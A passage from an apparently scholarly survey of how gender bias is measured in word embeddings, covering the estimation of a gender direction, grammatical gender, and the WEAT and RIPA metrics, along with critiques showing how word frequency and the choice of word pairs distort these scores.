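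Applying this idea to word embeddings raises a further problem, because the covariance depends on the list of words. A plain covariance over GloVe's 400,000 entries gives a rare surname as much weight as "she", and a different vocabulary would give different angles. Whitening is a reasonable convention and makes two analysts with equivalent tables agree, but it requires choosing a vocabulary instead of a matrix.

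### What narrows the choice in practice

Real programs do not pick at random from the tables that the training objective permits, and several things narrow the range.

The cleanest way to fix the angles is to penalise long vectors. Mu and colleagues added the squared lengths of all word and context vectors to the skip-gram loss and proved that, if both tables have full rank, only rotations and reflections then connect one best solution with another. In the example, the squared lengths of the six vectors add up to 24.4 in the original table and 67.1 in the stretched one, so the original has the lower penalty. The penalty has to apply to each set of vectors separately. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems built by matrix factorisation and found that a penalty on the *product* of the two tables leaves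 cosines arbitrary. In one extreme case, an equally good solution made every item similar only to itself. They left open whether the unique cosines from separate penalties are also the best ones for capturing meaning.

Yrjänäinen and colleagues object that the method of Mu and colleagues does not properly identify the model, because it still allows rotations. They are right, and this matters for averaging coordinates, but rotations do not change cosines. Their own method also removes the rotations by holding some context vectors fixed, but those vectors can be fixed at any linearly independent values. In the example, fixing the context vectors of "he" and "she" at (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives the original table, and fixing them at (0.67, 1) and (0.33, 2) gives the stretched one. Yrjänäinen and colleagues copied the values from a single best estimate, so their angles depend on that estimate's geometry.

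Normalising the vectors to length one also helps, but only if it is done during training. In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, a reply to Steck and colleagues, Bouhsine (2026) argues that the problem comes from training on dot products and then measuring cosines. If training keeps the vectors at length one, stretching the axes would break that constraint. (His proof overlooks that stretching one axis and shrinking another can leave the length of particular vectors unchanged, but this cannot happen for all the words of a large and varied vocabulary.) Normalising after training, as the 2016 gender study did with its Google News vectors, does not undo a stretch that is already there.

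Even without a penalty or constraint, the starting point affects which solution training reaches. Let $W$ and $C$ be the tables of word and context vectors, with one row per word. When gradient descent takes very small steps on a loss that depends only on $WC^\top$, the matrix $W^\top W - C^\top C$ stays constant. If both tables start close to zero, this difference stays close to zero, which pushes training towards an equal division of strength between words and contexts. *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (2025) derives the matching result for longer products, where factors that start out balanced share the singular values equally. In the example, the difference is zero for the original table and far from zero for the stretched one, so training from a small start would end up near the original.

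Real training takes larger and noisier steps, and GloVe's AdaGrad is not plain gradient descent, so the rule no longer holds exactly. Still, the tendency seems to extend beyond word embeddings. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the near-orthogonality of unrelated concepts under the ordinary dot product to a bias of gradient descent, but it also says the conditions for this can fail in real models. The random stretches that Carrington and colleagues applied to GloVe also suggest that training reaches a better geometry than a random draw would. Out of 1,000 randomly distorted tables, some matched human similarity ratings better than the original, but the original scored near the top of the range.

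### Two tables that agree

For gender, the most direct evidence comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words on the difference between "she" and "he" in both the word2vec table from Google News and a GloVe table from a web crawl. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of projections was 0.81. This statistic compares only the order of the words and ranges from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders).

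Such close agreement would be surprising if each program had stretched its embedding arbitrarily. Because the programs agree despite using different texts and training methods, the order of occupations from feminine to masculine is not peculiar to one program or one collection of news articles. The arbitrary stretching that the algebra allows therefore matters less in practice than the "teacher" example might suggest.

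The agreement does not show that the shared geometry is correct. Both methods fit dot products to similar statistics about neighbouring words, and both may tend to divide strength between words and contexts in the same way. That shared tendency would make their tables agree even if it had no meaning. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the projections and the position of zero. If every occupation in one table were shifted the same distance towards "he", many words would cross zero to the "he" side, but the correlation would not change.

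Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular geometry and that its angles are facts about that model. They add that anyone who attributes the angles to something more general than one training run must show that they are stable across random starts and repeated runs. The figure of 0.81 is some evidence that the order of occupations is stable, but a word as close to the middle as "teacher" could still change sides between runs.

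## How the gender direction is estimated

The figure of 0.81 came from one pair of words, "she" and "he". Most other work combines several pairs, which makes sense only if the differences between the two word vectors in each pair point in roughly the same direction.

### Why the differences should line up

The king and queen example pointed to a reason: two differences should be about equal if the probability ratios behind them agree. For she–he and woman–man, that means that for every context word $c$,

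$$\frac{P(c\mid \text{she})}{P(c\mid \text{he})}=\frac{P(c\mid \text{woman})}{P(c\mid \text{man})} .$$

Pennington and colleagues conjectured that the two differences match if and only if these ratios agree. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved this for skip-gram in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), assuming that training reaches Levy and Goldberg's target exactly.

If the ratios agree for every $c$, the two difference vectors have the same dot product with every context vector. Subtracting one from the other therefore gives a vector whose dot product with every context vector is zero. Because the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector has this property, so the two difference vectors are equal.

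Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a condition that involves only the four words. For two words $x$ and $y$, they compute $\log P(x\mid y)P(y\mid x)$, which is high when each word often occurs near the other. Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as this quantity rises. The four word vectors form a parallelogram if they lie in one plane and opposite sides have equal length, so the quantity must be the same for she–he as for woman–man, and the same for she–woman as for he–man.

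This version needs much stronger assumptions. Each context vector must be a scaled copy of the word vector, which training does not guarantee, and every word must be equally likely to appear again near itself. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) correctly objects that the second assumption is false in general, and that real embeddings have far too few dimensions to reach their target exactly. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compares word2vec vectors with a linear reconstruction from the PMI table and finds correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.8.

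Still, the condition predicts fairly well which analogies work. Across 14 categories of the word2vec test, accuracy was lower where the quantity varied more from pair to pair (a correlation of −0.70). The variance was 0.345 and the accuracy 95.4% for common countries and their capitals, 2.897 and 83.6% for family pairs such as brother and sister, and 4.008 and 9.2% for countries and their currencies. The family pairs are among the less regular relations by this measure, with only four categories varying more, but their accuracy was the sixth highest.

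In the simplified model of language used by Korchinski and colleagues, the ratios agree because the PMI of two words is a sum with one term per attribute. Switching a word from masculine to feminine therefore changes only the gender term, whether or not the word is also royal.

The pattern persists even when much of the table is missing or noisy. An attribute affects the whole table, so its strength grows in proportion to the number of words, while the strength of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. In one simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added noise to the rest. Analogies still worked very well in embeddings with 12 or more dimensions. The model doesn't cover words with several senses, such as "bank".

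*Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) derives parallelograms without using word counts. It considers four people, one for each combination of being a writer or not and being published or not. If an embedding lets a reader recover both facts about each person exactly and uses as few dimensions as possible, the four points must form a parallelogram. But trained embeddings do not allow exact recovery, and the paper attributes their parallelograms to co-occurrence statistics.

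### Ten pairs and one component

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* set out the procedure that most later work copies or modifies. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose ten gender pairs and first checked that each matched what people mean by gender. They asked crowd workers in the United States for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and for words that carry a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". From each list they kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often. With each pair, they classified a word as female if its vector was closer to the female member of the pair.

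| Pair | Correct on definitional words | Correct on stereotype words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Every pair scores above the 50% expected from guessing, so each captures something that people recognise as gender. With 100 words in each list, a difference of two or three points means little. The 12-point gap for Mary–John is harder to dismiss. That pair separates stereotypes better than definitions, whereas woman–man does the opposite.

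The next step combines the pairs. For each pair, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the midpoint of the two vectors from both of them. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two words of pair $i$, this leaves $d_i/2$ for one word and $-d_i/2$ for the other. They then took the first principal component of the resulting 20 vectors, which is the unit vector $g$ that makes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} (g\cdot d_i)^2$$

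as large as possible. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) prove the equivalence with principal component analysis in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*.

Centring each pair separately is essential because principal component analysis usually starts by subtracting the average of all the vectors. With ten differences that all run from masculine to feminine, this step would remove what they have in common, which is the gender direction, and the leading component would show how the pairs differ. Centring each pair on its own midpoint gives 20 vectors that already average to zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing.

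Any ten vectors have a first component, so testing whether this one reflects gender requires a comparison with random vectors. Ten differences of equal length at right angles to each other would give each component 10% of the variance. Random vectors in 300 dimensions come close to this, with percentages that decline gradually. Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged 1,000 random draws for comparison and found that the first component of the real differences stood far above the others, which did not happen in the random case. *It's All in the Name* (2019) reimplements the method and reports a first component that accounts for more than 40% of the variance.

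That is well above chance, but the differences are much less parallel than the usual diagrams show. If ten differences had equal length and the same angle between every pair, a share of 40% would correspond to an angle of about 70 degrees.

Adding further components does not seem to help much. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) reports one important gender direction and finds that the remaining ones look much like those of a random subspace. This supports using a single direction for what the pairs share. The rest of each difference may still be meaningful, because something specific to one pair would not show up as a shared component.

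### Why real pairs diverge

Part of the divergence comes from words with several senses. "Man" can mean a male person, people in general, an exclamation ("oh man!") or a verb ("man the station"), and training combines the neighbouring words from all these uses into one vector. "Woman" doesn't have a matching set of uses. Similarly, "grandfather" can be a verb ("grandfather a regulation"), but "grandmother" is not used this way.

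The words in these pairs also carry stereotypes of their own. In the Google News table, for example, "male" and "female" both fall on the feminine side of the gender direction, with "female" further out. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" cause this.

The rest is sampling noise, because any text is finite and a rare word's counts could easily have been different. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the gap between skip-gram's dot products and their targets on Wikipedia and found that it varied less for word pairs that occur together more often. This is a reason to estimate the gender direction from pronouns rather than from pairs such as "landlady" and "landlord".

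With a share of 40%, the first component leaves out more than half of the squared length of the differences. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, point out that a word can have a projection of zero on the first component and still lean towards one side of a particular pair. Ruling this out for all ten pairs requires the whole space that their differences span, which can have ten dimensions. Even that space covers only the pairs on the list, and the difference between "policewoman" and "policeman" may point outside it.

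### Averages, components and classifiers

Researchers have several other ways to get a direction from the same words. The invented table from the discussion of axes had "he" at (2, 1), "she" at (1, 2), "man" at (3, 1), "woman" at (2, 3) and "nurse" at (1, 3). Six estimates give these results:

| Method | Direction, scaled to length one | Projection of "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| she − he | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
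| woman − man | (−0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 |
| Mean of the two differences | (−0.55, 0.83) | 1.94 |
| First principal component | (−0.53, 0.85) | 2.03 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | (−0.53, 0.85) | 2.01 |
| Support vector machine | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |

The principal component lies closer to "woman" minus "man" than the mean does, because that difference is relatively long and the method weights each difference by its squared length. Scaling every difference to length one beforehand removes this effect. The component's sign is arbitrary, so the analyst has to decide which end is feminine.

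The last two methods are linear classifiers, which find a boundary between words labelled feminine and words labelled masculine. The words don't have to be paired. The gender direction is perpendicular to the boundary. A support vector machine places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest words on either side. Here "he" and "she" determine the boundary, and adding "man" and "woman" doesn't move it.

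Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the difference between the two group averages and corrects it for the spread within each group, so that a direction in which feminine words vary a lot among themselves counts for less. If someone stretches the embedding table and recomputes the direction, every word keeps the same LDA score, whereas its projection on the mean difference can change. But LDA has to estimate the spread in every direction, which is impossible with only twenty words in 300 dimensions, so it needs hundreds of labelled words or some extra assumption.

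Estimating the direction from a single pair requires choosing which pair to use. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) tested five pronoun pairs on a GloVe table. They removed each pair's direction in turn and measured how close this brought the two words of other gender pairs from the dictionary database WordNet. Removing the direction between "himself" and "herself" brought them closest. The same pair was among the best in the crowd test, perhaps because these words have hardly any other senses. Testing on words not used in the estimate is a sensible way to choose, and the same test would work for averages and components.

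### How much the choice of pairs matters

Ethayarajh and colleagues argued in 2019 that replacing man–woman with king–queen would make a negligible difference to a projection. They assumed that the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, but real pairs often do not.

*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) scored 320 professions with each of ten word pairs to test whether the pairs agreed on which professions lean female and which lean male. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across four measures of bias, kappa was between 0.29 and 0.45. "Professor" leaned female with some pairs and male with others, and results also differed for plural and capitalised forms.

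These low figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Kappa here measures only agreement about which side a word falls on, and many professions lie close to the middle, where a small change in the direction moves them to the other side. Two pairs could rank the professions in nearly the same order and still put dozens of them on different sides. The low agreement is a good reason not to report that a profession is "female-biased" based on one pair, but this concern applies much less to professions far from the middle, such as "nurse".

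Adding more pairs reduces noise but cannot correct a list that is skewed as a whole. Antoniak and Mimno warned that the word lists used to measure bias can themselves be biased, and that researchers should examine the reasons behind a list before using it. Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, set out to reproduce the work behind this warning. A list of first-name pairs like Mary–John, for example, would produce a direction that leans towards stereotypes, so any stereotypes a researcher then found along it would come partly from the names themselves.

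### Is gender a straight line?

All these methods assume that gender varies along a straight line, or at least within a flat subspace. Vargas and Cotterell call this the linear subspace hypothesis, and note that we have no prior reason to expect something as complicated as gender bias to be linear. To test it, they used kernels to build a nonlinear version of the ten-pair method. A kernel is a function that compares word vectors as if they had first been mapped into a space with many more dimensions, where a straight line can correspond to a curve among the original vectors.

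They removed the gender component with the straight and the curved methods, then trained a non-linear classifier to tell formerly masculine words from formerly feminine ones. They trained it on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. On the Google News table, its accuracy was 97.4% before removal, 70.2% after the straight method, and between 71.5% and 72.0% after the three main curved methods. On GloVe, its accuracy was 75.7% after the straight method, about the same after two of the curved methods, and 91.4% after the third.

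Curvature therefore brought no real benefit, and Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption. But the sets were balanced, so a classifier with no information would score 50%, well below 70.2%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) states a stronger form of the hypothesis, that the subspace contains *all* the gender information. The experiment does not support that form, at least for the subspace that this method finds.

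Vargas and Cotterell also warn that another non-linear method might do better. Their non-linear methods share the weaknesses of the original, including its reliance on a short list of word pairs, which gives little chance of detecting a curve. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) cites doubts about the original method as a reason to look for a different non-linear approach.

Language models do not always represent concepts linearly. Lee and colleagues list studies in which gender follows a straight direction and others in which the days of the week lie on a circle. They also observe that "gender" can mean different things in such studies. One study changes "king" to "queen", while another examines sentences about a nurse. Evidence that gender is linear in the first case does not show that it is linear in the second.

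### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish and French, every noun is masculine or feminine, including the words for table and bridge. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so a noun's gender strongly affects which words occur near it. A gender direction estimated as in English would mix this grammatical pattern with words' associations with men and women. According to *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020), the grammatical effect is larger. Reducing words to their dictionary forms before training, as Kann did, may weaken both.

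*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) separates semantic gender from grammatical gender by estimating a direction for each. It finds the semantic direction much as in English, by applying principal component analysis to pairs of words that are masculine and feminine by definition. A noun such as the word for "table" has no counterpart of the other gender to subtract, so the study finds the grammatical direction by applying linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to labelled nouns. It then projects the semantic direction onto the grammatical one and subtracts the result from the semantic direction. The remaining direction should reflect semantic gender without the grammar, but the subtraction also removes anything the two share.

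Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extended this to language models, where a noun's vector depends on its sentence. They collected 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French inanimate nouns, half of them masculine. Each noun appeared in short, neutral template sentences and in natural sentences from Wikipedia. They estimated a grammatical gender direction from the final layer of four models in three ways: the difference between the masculine and feminine averages (the centroid method), a support vector machine, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

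Removing a good grammatical direction should eliminate the gender difference in nouns for things but preserve it in words for people. Xiao and Li therefore removed each direction and measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns disappeared, and how much of the gap remained in 100 pairs of occupation words such as "actor" and "actriz". The last column combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

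| Method | Gap removed from nouns | Gap kept in occupations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li conclude that the simple centroid is the best estimator, but the scoring appears to favour it from the start. Removing the difference between two group averages makes the averages coincide, so no gap between them can remain along any direction. They tested on nouns held out from the estimate, where this holds only approximately, but with thousands of nouns the approximation is close. A high noun score for the centroid is therefore nearly guaranteed. (Two of the printed formulas measure the gap along the very direction just removed, which would give zero for every word. The reported scores make sense only with the study's other definition, which uses a separate semantic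 direction.)

Their other conclusion, that template sentences give a purer direction than natural ones, does not fit their results. With the centroid and no weighting of nouns, templates had the higher combined score in three of the six combinations of language and model, and natural sentences in the other three. The average score was 0.882 for templates and 0.876 for natural sentences.

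## Measuring bias by projection and by association

Researchers can use a gender direction to give every word a gender score. The meaning of a particular score, including zero, is less obvious. Most scores in use are built from cosines or dot products between word vectors, so they depend on an inner product that training does not determine.

### Projecting occupations

In the Google News table, the occupations with the most feminine projections on "she" minus "he" are "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and the most masculine are "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowd workers in the United States judge whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between the projections and these judgements was 0.51, so the projections tend to match popular stereotypes but rank many occupations differently.

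To describe a whole table with one number, Bolukbasi and colleagues took a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral and averaged the size of their cosines with the gender direction $g$:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|^c .$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. With $c=1$ it is a plain average. With $c=0$ any word with even the slightest gender component counts as 1, so almost every real table would score 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this setting for uses such as college admissions, where even a small preference would be unacceptable. A score of zero means that every word in $N$ is perpendicular to $g$. Taking absolute values stops feminine and masculine words from cancelling out, but the score then doesn't show which way the words lean.

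For 327 occupations and $c=1$, the score was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. They did not give a baseline, but a random direction would score about 0.05, so the gender direction scores less than twice as high. The order of the occupations is better evidence of bias than the 0.08 score.

### Softball and the receptionist

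Gender can also affect the similarity of two words that are both supposed to be neutral. To measure this indirect bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues split each word vector of length one into its part along the gender direction and the remainder, $w_\perp$. They then compared the similarity of two words before and after removing the gender part:

$$\beta(w,v) = \frac{w\cdot v - \dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v} .$$

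The second term in the numerator is the cosine between the two remainders, so $\beta$ is the fraction of the original similarity that disappears when the gender component is removed. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" tests this measure by projecting occupations onto the difference between "softball" and "football" and examining the five most extreme words at each end.

| Softball end | β with "softball" | Football end | β with "football" |
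|---|---|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% | footballer | 2% |
| bookkeeper | 20% | businessman | 31% |
| receptionist | 67% | pundit | 10% |
| registered nurse | 29% | maestro | 42% |
| waitress | 35% | cleric | 2% |

The result is encouraging. Removing gender does not change the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball", which makes sense because pitchers play softball, but it removes two thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

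But $\beta$ can exceed 100%, so it is not a true percentage. If two words have projections of 0.3 and 0.2 on the gender direction, $\beta$ is 6% when their cosine is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1, and 207% when it is 0.03. A high value can therefore mean that two words have little in common apart from gender, as receptionists and softball presumably do, rather than that either word is strongly gendered.

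A $\beta$ of zero is also ambiguous. Two words with no gender component score zero, but so does any word compared with itself, and two near-synonyms score close to zero even if both are strongly feminine. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth for how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender.

### Computer programmer and homemaker

The most famous evidence of bias in word embeddings is the analogy in the title of the 2016 study. In the Google News table, the standard search returns "homemaker" for "computer programmer" minus "man" plus "woman". Like the "doctor" example, this result depends on the ban on returning input words. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the ban, the search returned "computer programmer".

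Bolukbasi and colleagues disclosed the ban in an appendix. The ban makes sense for king and queen, where the right answer is a different word, but not for an occupation, where the right answer can be the same word.

Most of their analogies came from another method, which takes only "she" and "he" as input and searches for pairs of words whose difference runs in the same direction:

$$S(x,y) = \begin{cases}\cos(\text{she}-\text{he},\; x-y) & \text{if } \|x-y\|\le\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

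The threshold $\delta$, set to 1, keeps the two words reasonably close in meaning. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of them called 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 pairs stereotypes, such as sewing and carpentry. This method is fairer because nobody has to pick an occupation to ask about. It still can't pair "doctor" with "doctor", because the difference between two identical words is the zero vector, which has no direction.

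The results also depend heavily on the settings. Nissim and colleagues used this rule to find the feminine partner of "doctor" and, by varying the threshold and vocabulary size, got "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "nurse midwife" or "woman". The original study kept only words from the 50,000 most frequent entries, which excluded "gynecologist" (ranked 51,839th) and "computer programmer" (57,255th), so its pair search could not have produced the analogy in its title.

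It is also unclear what relationship such an analogy reflects. "Gynecologist" may reflect who the patients are rather than who does the job. Nissim and colleagues found that a man or a woman is to a doctor as a dog is to a veterinarian, where the dog is clearly the patient. They also describe a 2019 study of racial bias in which researchers accidentally ran a query backwards and still found, further down the list of answers, a word that fitted the stereotype they expected.

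"Homemaker" is still the most feminine occupation in the Google News table by projection. The analogy adds little to that fact except drama.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure, for example, how much faster people pair female names with family words than with career words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosines. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in a 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, and *Science* published the final version in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

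The test starts with a score for a single word $w$ and two sets of attribute words, such as female words $A$ and male words $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b) .$$

This score is closely related to projection. If all the vectors have length one, it equals the dot product of $w$ with the difference between the average female vector and the average male vector. A score of zero means that $w$ is, on average, as similar to the female words as to the male ones.

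WEAT then compares two sets of target words, such as arts words $X$ and maths words $Y$. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in $X$ minus the sum in $Y$, and the effect size is

$$d = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)} ,$$

which ranges from −2 to 2. To get a p-value, the test considers every way of splitting the pooled target words into two equal groups and counts the share of splits with a larger statistic than the real one. An effect size of zero means only that the two target sets lean equally. Arts words and maths words could both lean heavily male and the test would report nothing.

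Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from the psychological studies they wanted to replicate.

| Association tested | Effect size in GloVe | Effect size in people | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female names with family, male names with career | 1.81 | 0.72 | 38,797 |
| Female words with arts, male words with mathematics | 1.06 | 0.82 | 28,108 |
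| Female words with arts, male words with science | 1.24 | 1.47 | 83 |

Every association was in the expected direction, but the two columns of effect sizes are not comparable. The effects are divided by the variation among people in one column and by the variation among words in the other, so the first row does not show that GloVe is more biased than the public.

Tests of this type do not always find a difference. Sutton and colleagues used much longer word lists from a psychological dictionary and found no clear difference in how strongly male and female names were associated with positive or negative emotions.

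Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored 50 occupations with a variant of $s(w,A,B)$ that divides the original score by the spread of the word's cosines with all the gender words. The correlation between these scores and the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics was 0.90. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name was 0.84. The occupation scores from GloVe and word2vec were also similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, close to the 0.81 for projections.

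This makes it very hard to dismiss gender scores as noise, but it also makes it harder to call them bias. If "nurse" has a feminine score partly because most nurses are women, the score mixes a fact about employment with any additional stereotype, and the formula doesn't separate the two. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues avoid the problem by defining bias as any regularity that a program learns from data. They reserve "prejudice" for harmful regularities, which no algorithm can identify without knowledge of society.

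### Door and curtain

WEAT's effect size measures how cleanly the two target sets separate, not how strong the associations are. If every association were divided by 100, the standard deviation in the denominator would also be divided by 100, and $d$ would stay the same.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 what happens in the extreme case where each set holds a single word. Let the two target words have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. Their standard deviation is half the distance between them, so

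$$d = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{|s_1 - s_2|/2} = \pm 2 .$$

The effect size is as large as possible whenever the scores differ at all. Comparing "dog" with "cat" on "womanly" and "manly" gives an effect size of 2, even though the scores differ by only 0.001.

They also showed that a user can easily get a desired result by choosing the gender words. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". The WEAT p-value is 0 in both cases.

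That p-value is less alarming than it looks. Two words can be split in only two ways, and the test counts only splits that score higher than the real one, so the p-value must be 0 or 0.5. Permutation tests usually count the real split too, which would make 0.5 the lowest possible p-value here. The gender tests of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had eight words in each target set, which allows 12,870 splits, so this proof does not overturn them. The switch from "man" and "woman" to "masculine" and "feminine" is a more general problem, because it comes from the choice of pairs and would affect a projection just as much.

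The other flaw that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved applies to word sets of any size. A cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors, and in skip-gram a word's length depends on how frequent the word is. If a word has length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both "he" and "she", then under their assumptions it is equally associated with the two pronouns in the text. But if "he" has length 5 and "she" has length 4, the cosines are 0.20 and 0.25, and WEAT gives the word a feminine score of 0.05. Such a word scores zero only if the two gender words are equally frequent.

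### RIPA, and whether skip-gram amplifies the text

Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore proposed a measure without the division, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It is the plain dot product of an unnormalised word vector with a relation vector $b$ of length one, where $b$ is the first principal component of the differences between gender pairs. With a single pair $(x,y)$, and under the strong assumptions behind their earlier proofs (exact training, and context vectors that are scaled copies of word vectors), RIPA has a direct interpretation in terms of the text:

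$$w\cdot b = K\,\log\frac{P(w\mid x)}{P(w\mid y)} ,$$

where $K$ depends on the pair but not on $w$. A score of zero then means that $w$ is as probable near $x$ as near $y$. This does not mean that $w$ appears equally often with both. In a text with three times as many occurrences of "he" as of "she", a word with a score of zero has three times as many "he" neighbours.

The formula gives the RIPA score expected from counts alone, so comparing it with the actual score can show whether training exaggerates the gender associations in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and averaged over the ten usual gender pairs. Negative scores are feminine, and the last three rows give the average absolute score.

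| Words | Score predicted from the text | Score in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 other words, chosen at random | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Ordinary words are no more gendered in the embedding than in the text, but stereotyped words are nearly twice as gendered, and words gendered by definition are more than twice as gendered. "Nurse" is more than five times as gendered. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute these increases to indirect similarity. An embedding with too few dimensions to fit every co-occurrence count tends to place words close together if they share many neighbours in the text, even if they seldom occur near each other. "Nurse" would move towards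 "she" because both appear near many of the same words.

The comparison depends on two estimated constants. A wrong estimate would rescale all the predicted scores by roughly the same factor, so it can't explain why only some groups' scores grew. The choice of words is a bigger concern. The stereotyped words came from the crowd-rated analogies of 2016, which a program had picked because they lay along the gender direction of another embedding. Words selected for being strongly gendered in one embedding are likely to look more gendered in a second embedding than in the raw text. The evidence for amplification is therefore good for particular words like "nurse", but the average for stereotyped words probably overstates the amplification.

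### Gender scores from shuffled text

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the frequency problem to go largely unnoticed for gender, since "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common. But in the English Wikipedia of April 2021, the pronoun "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, tested how much word frequency affects bias scores. They scored words with $s(w,A,B)$, using eight female and eight male words. In the standard GloVe table, the 3,000 or so most frequent words lean male on average and rarer words lean female. In the Google News table, the 100 most frequent words lean male.

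Frequent words might lean male because they really do have more masculine associations. To test this, the researchers shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order five times and trained embeddings on the shuffled text. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys every association between words, so a sound measure should give roughly zero for every word. But frequent words still leaned male with both skip-gram and GloVe, and the effect was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with skip-gram.

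Valentini and colleagues did not test whether RIPA would do better. In a companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (2022), they found that frequency dominates the two leading principal components of skip-gram vectors trained on shuffled text. If frequent and less frequent words occupy different regions, the difference between "he" and "she" presumably points partly from one region to the other, and leaving out the division by length, as RIPA does, would not remove that frequency component.

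The companion study also changed the frequency of "he" directly, by deleting random sentences that contained it, which left the typical contexts of "he" unchanged. As "he" became rarer, scores from all three training methods shifted. In GloVe, frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and rare words moved towards the other. With few enough occurrences of "he", "war" and "battle" scored as more feminine than "hostess", and "lioness" as more masculine than "wrestler". The rarest setting left about 10,000 occurrences of "he" against more than 3 million of "she", a ratio far from that of any normal text. But a researcher who compares novels from two centuries, with different proportions of "he" and "she", could mistake a milder version of this shift for a change in stereotypes.

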